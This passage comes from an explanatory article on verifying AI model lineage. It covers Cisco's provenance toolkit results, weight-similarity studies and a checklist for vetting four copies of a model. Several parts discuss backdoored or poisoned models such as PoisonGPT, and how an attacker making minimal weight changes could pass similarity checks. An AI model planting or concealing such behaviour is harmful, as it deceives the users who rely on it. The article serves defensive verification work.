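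Cisco tested the kit on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated ones and classified 107 of the 111 correctly. The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tune and quantization. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives an accuracy of 96.4%, a precision of 98.1% (the share of reported matches that were right) and a recall of 94.6% (the share of related pairs it found). That works out to about three related pairs missed and one unrelated pair wrongly matched. Cisco attributes all four errors to drastic changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4, but such changes explain a missed match better than a false one.

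Accuracy may be lower on unfamiliar models. According to the documentation for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, Cisco set the importance of each signal using a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one. The documentation also shows that matching configurations are enough for a verdict of "Confirmed Match", regardless of the weights. This is hard to reconcile with Cisco's own statement that a configuration can't show whether somebody copied the weights. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* makes a similar criticism of methods that depend on architecture. A careful user should look at the identity score as well as the verdict.

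*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a single model's weights can identify what it was built from. The study examined NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built on Alibaba's Qwen weights, according to its documentation. A signature from NVIDIA would show who published these models but not that they were derived from Qwen. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184 and calculated the share that were Qwen models. That share averaged 20.9% for the 22 Nemotron models built on Qwen and 11.9% for nine built on NVIDIA's own weights. Qwen models made up 12.0% of the catalogue.

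The averages differ, but in both groups the share for individual models ranged from 7% to 33%, or one to five of the 15, so nobody could tell a model's group from this count alone. Chang and colleagues treat similarity as a reason to investigate a model's origin, not as proof of it.

Even knowing a model's ancestry for certain would not show that a change to it was benign. Attackers start from a good model because they want everything except the planted behaviour to keep working, so PoisonGPT would probably have scored very close to GPT-J. A careful attacker may also change less than an honest fine-tuner. In the example above, an attacker who changed only the first weight, from 0.26 to 0.27, would score 0.9999, slightly higher than the honest version. Chang and colleagues make the related point that lineage shows how a flaw in the parent could have reached the new model, but only testing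 can show whether it did.

Customers who reach a model through a company's servers have no file to hash or compare. Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, tested 182 model variants using only the probability the server reports for each piece of text. A true descendant scored higher than a similar non-descendant 85% to 100% of the time, depending on which of the six model families was tested. But the method could not identify which descendant the company was running, so it can't distinguish an honest fine-tune from a tampered copy.

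### A procedure, and four files

A recipient with an unfamiliar copy of a model can combine this evidence in the following order:

1. Check the files against the original publisher's signature, using an identity from an independent source. If the check succeeds, she has the original.
2. If it fails, download the files again and see which ones differ.
3. Look at the name and account. If someone is offering the file as the original, reject it and tell the original's publisher.
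4. If someone is offering it as a derivative, check who signed it and whether that is the expected maker.
5. Compare the parent's digest in the signed statement with the one in the original publisher's manifest.
6. If there is no signed statement, rebuild the file from the signed parent. If that isn't possible, compare the weights.
7. Test any derivative as a new model, and don't run scripts that come with it without reading them.

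Suppose she finds four versions of marrowby-summary:

| Offered as | Account | Root digest | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| marrowby-summary | Marrowby | c41d | Marrowby's |
| marrowby-summary-legal | Pellam Tools | 8e07 | Pellam's, with c41d declared as the parent |
| marrowby-summary-4bit | tinquill, a volunteer with years of well-regarded uploads | 2fb6 | None |
| marrowby-summary | marrowby-ai | 91da | None |

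Marrowby's own file passes at step 1, which confirms that the release is Marrowby's. Passing does not show whether the model was faulty before Marrowby signed it or how it will behave in the recipient's setup.

Pellam's file fails Marrowby's check, as it should. Pellam's signature verifies, and the declared parent is Marrowby's real release. If the two models also have a high identity score, the claim about the parent is plausible. She still has only Pellam's word for what it trained the model on and whether it did anything else. The fine-tuning may have weakened safeguards or added a backdoor, and any fault in Marrowby's model may remain. Marrowby's test results don't apply to Pellam's model, since Marrowby tested c41d.

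She can't confirm that tinquill's file came from tinquill. She has to trust the hub's record of who uploaded it and assume that nobody has taken over the account. The best remedy is to quantize Marrowby's signed original herself. If she uses the same tool, version and settings as tinquill and gets the digest 2fb6, she no longer needs to trust tinquill or the hub. If she gets a different digest, tinquill may simply have used another version of the tool.

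She could then compare the individual weights. If the quantization rounds to the nearest tenth, no weight should move by more than 0.05, so a change from 0.26 to 0.5 needs an explanation. Some quantization methods don't round to the nearest value, though, so a larger change is not proof of tampering. A skilled attacker could also hide changes within the limit. If the rebuild doesn't match, she still won't know whether somebody altered the file, so using her own version is safer. These comparisons also don't show whether the rounding itself has weakened the model's safeguards.

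She should reject the file from marrowby-ai at step 3, because it carries the original's name but fails the original's check on a second download. She doesn't know who altered it, why, or what it does. It could be a genuine new version that Marrowby uploaded from a second account and forgot to sign, which Marrowby can confirm. If Marrowby doesn't recognise the digest, it can ask the hub to remove the file and publish the full 91da digest so that people who already have this copy can identify it.
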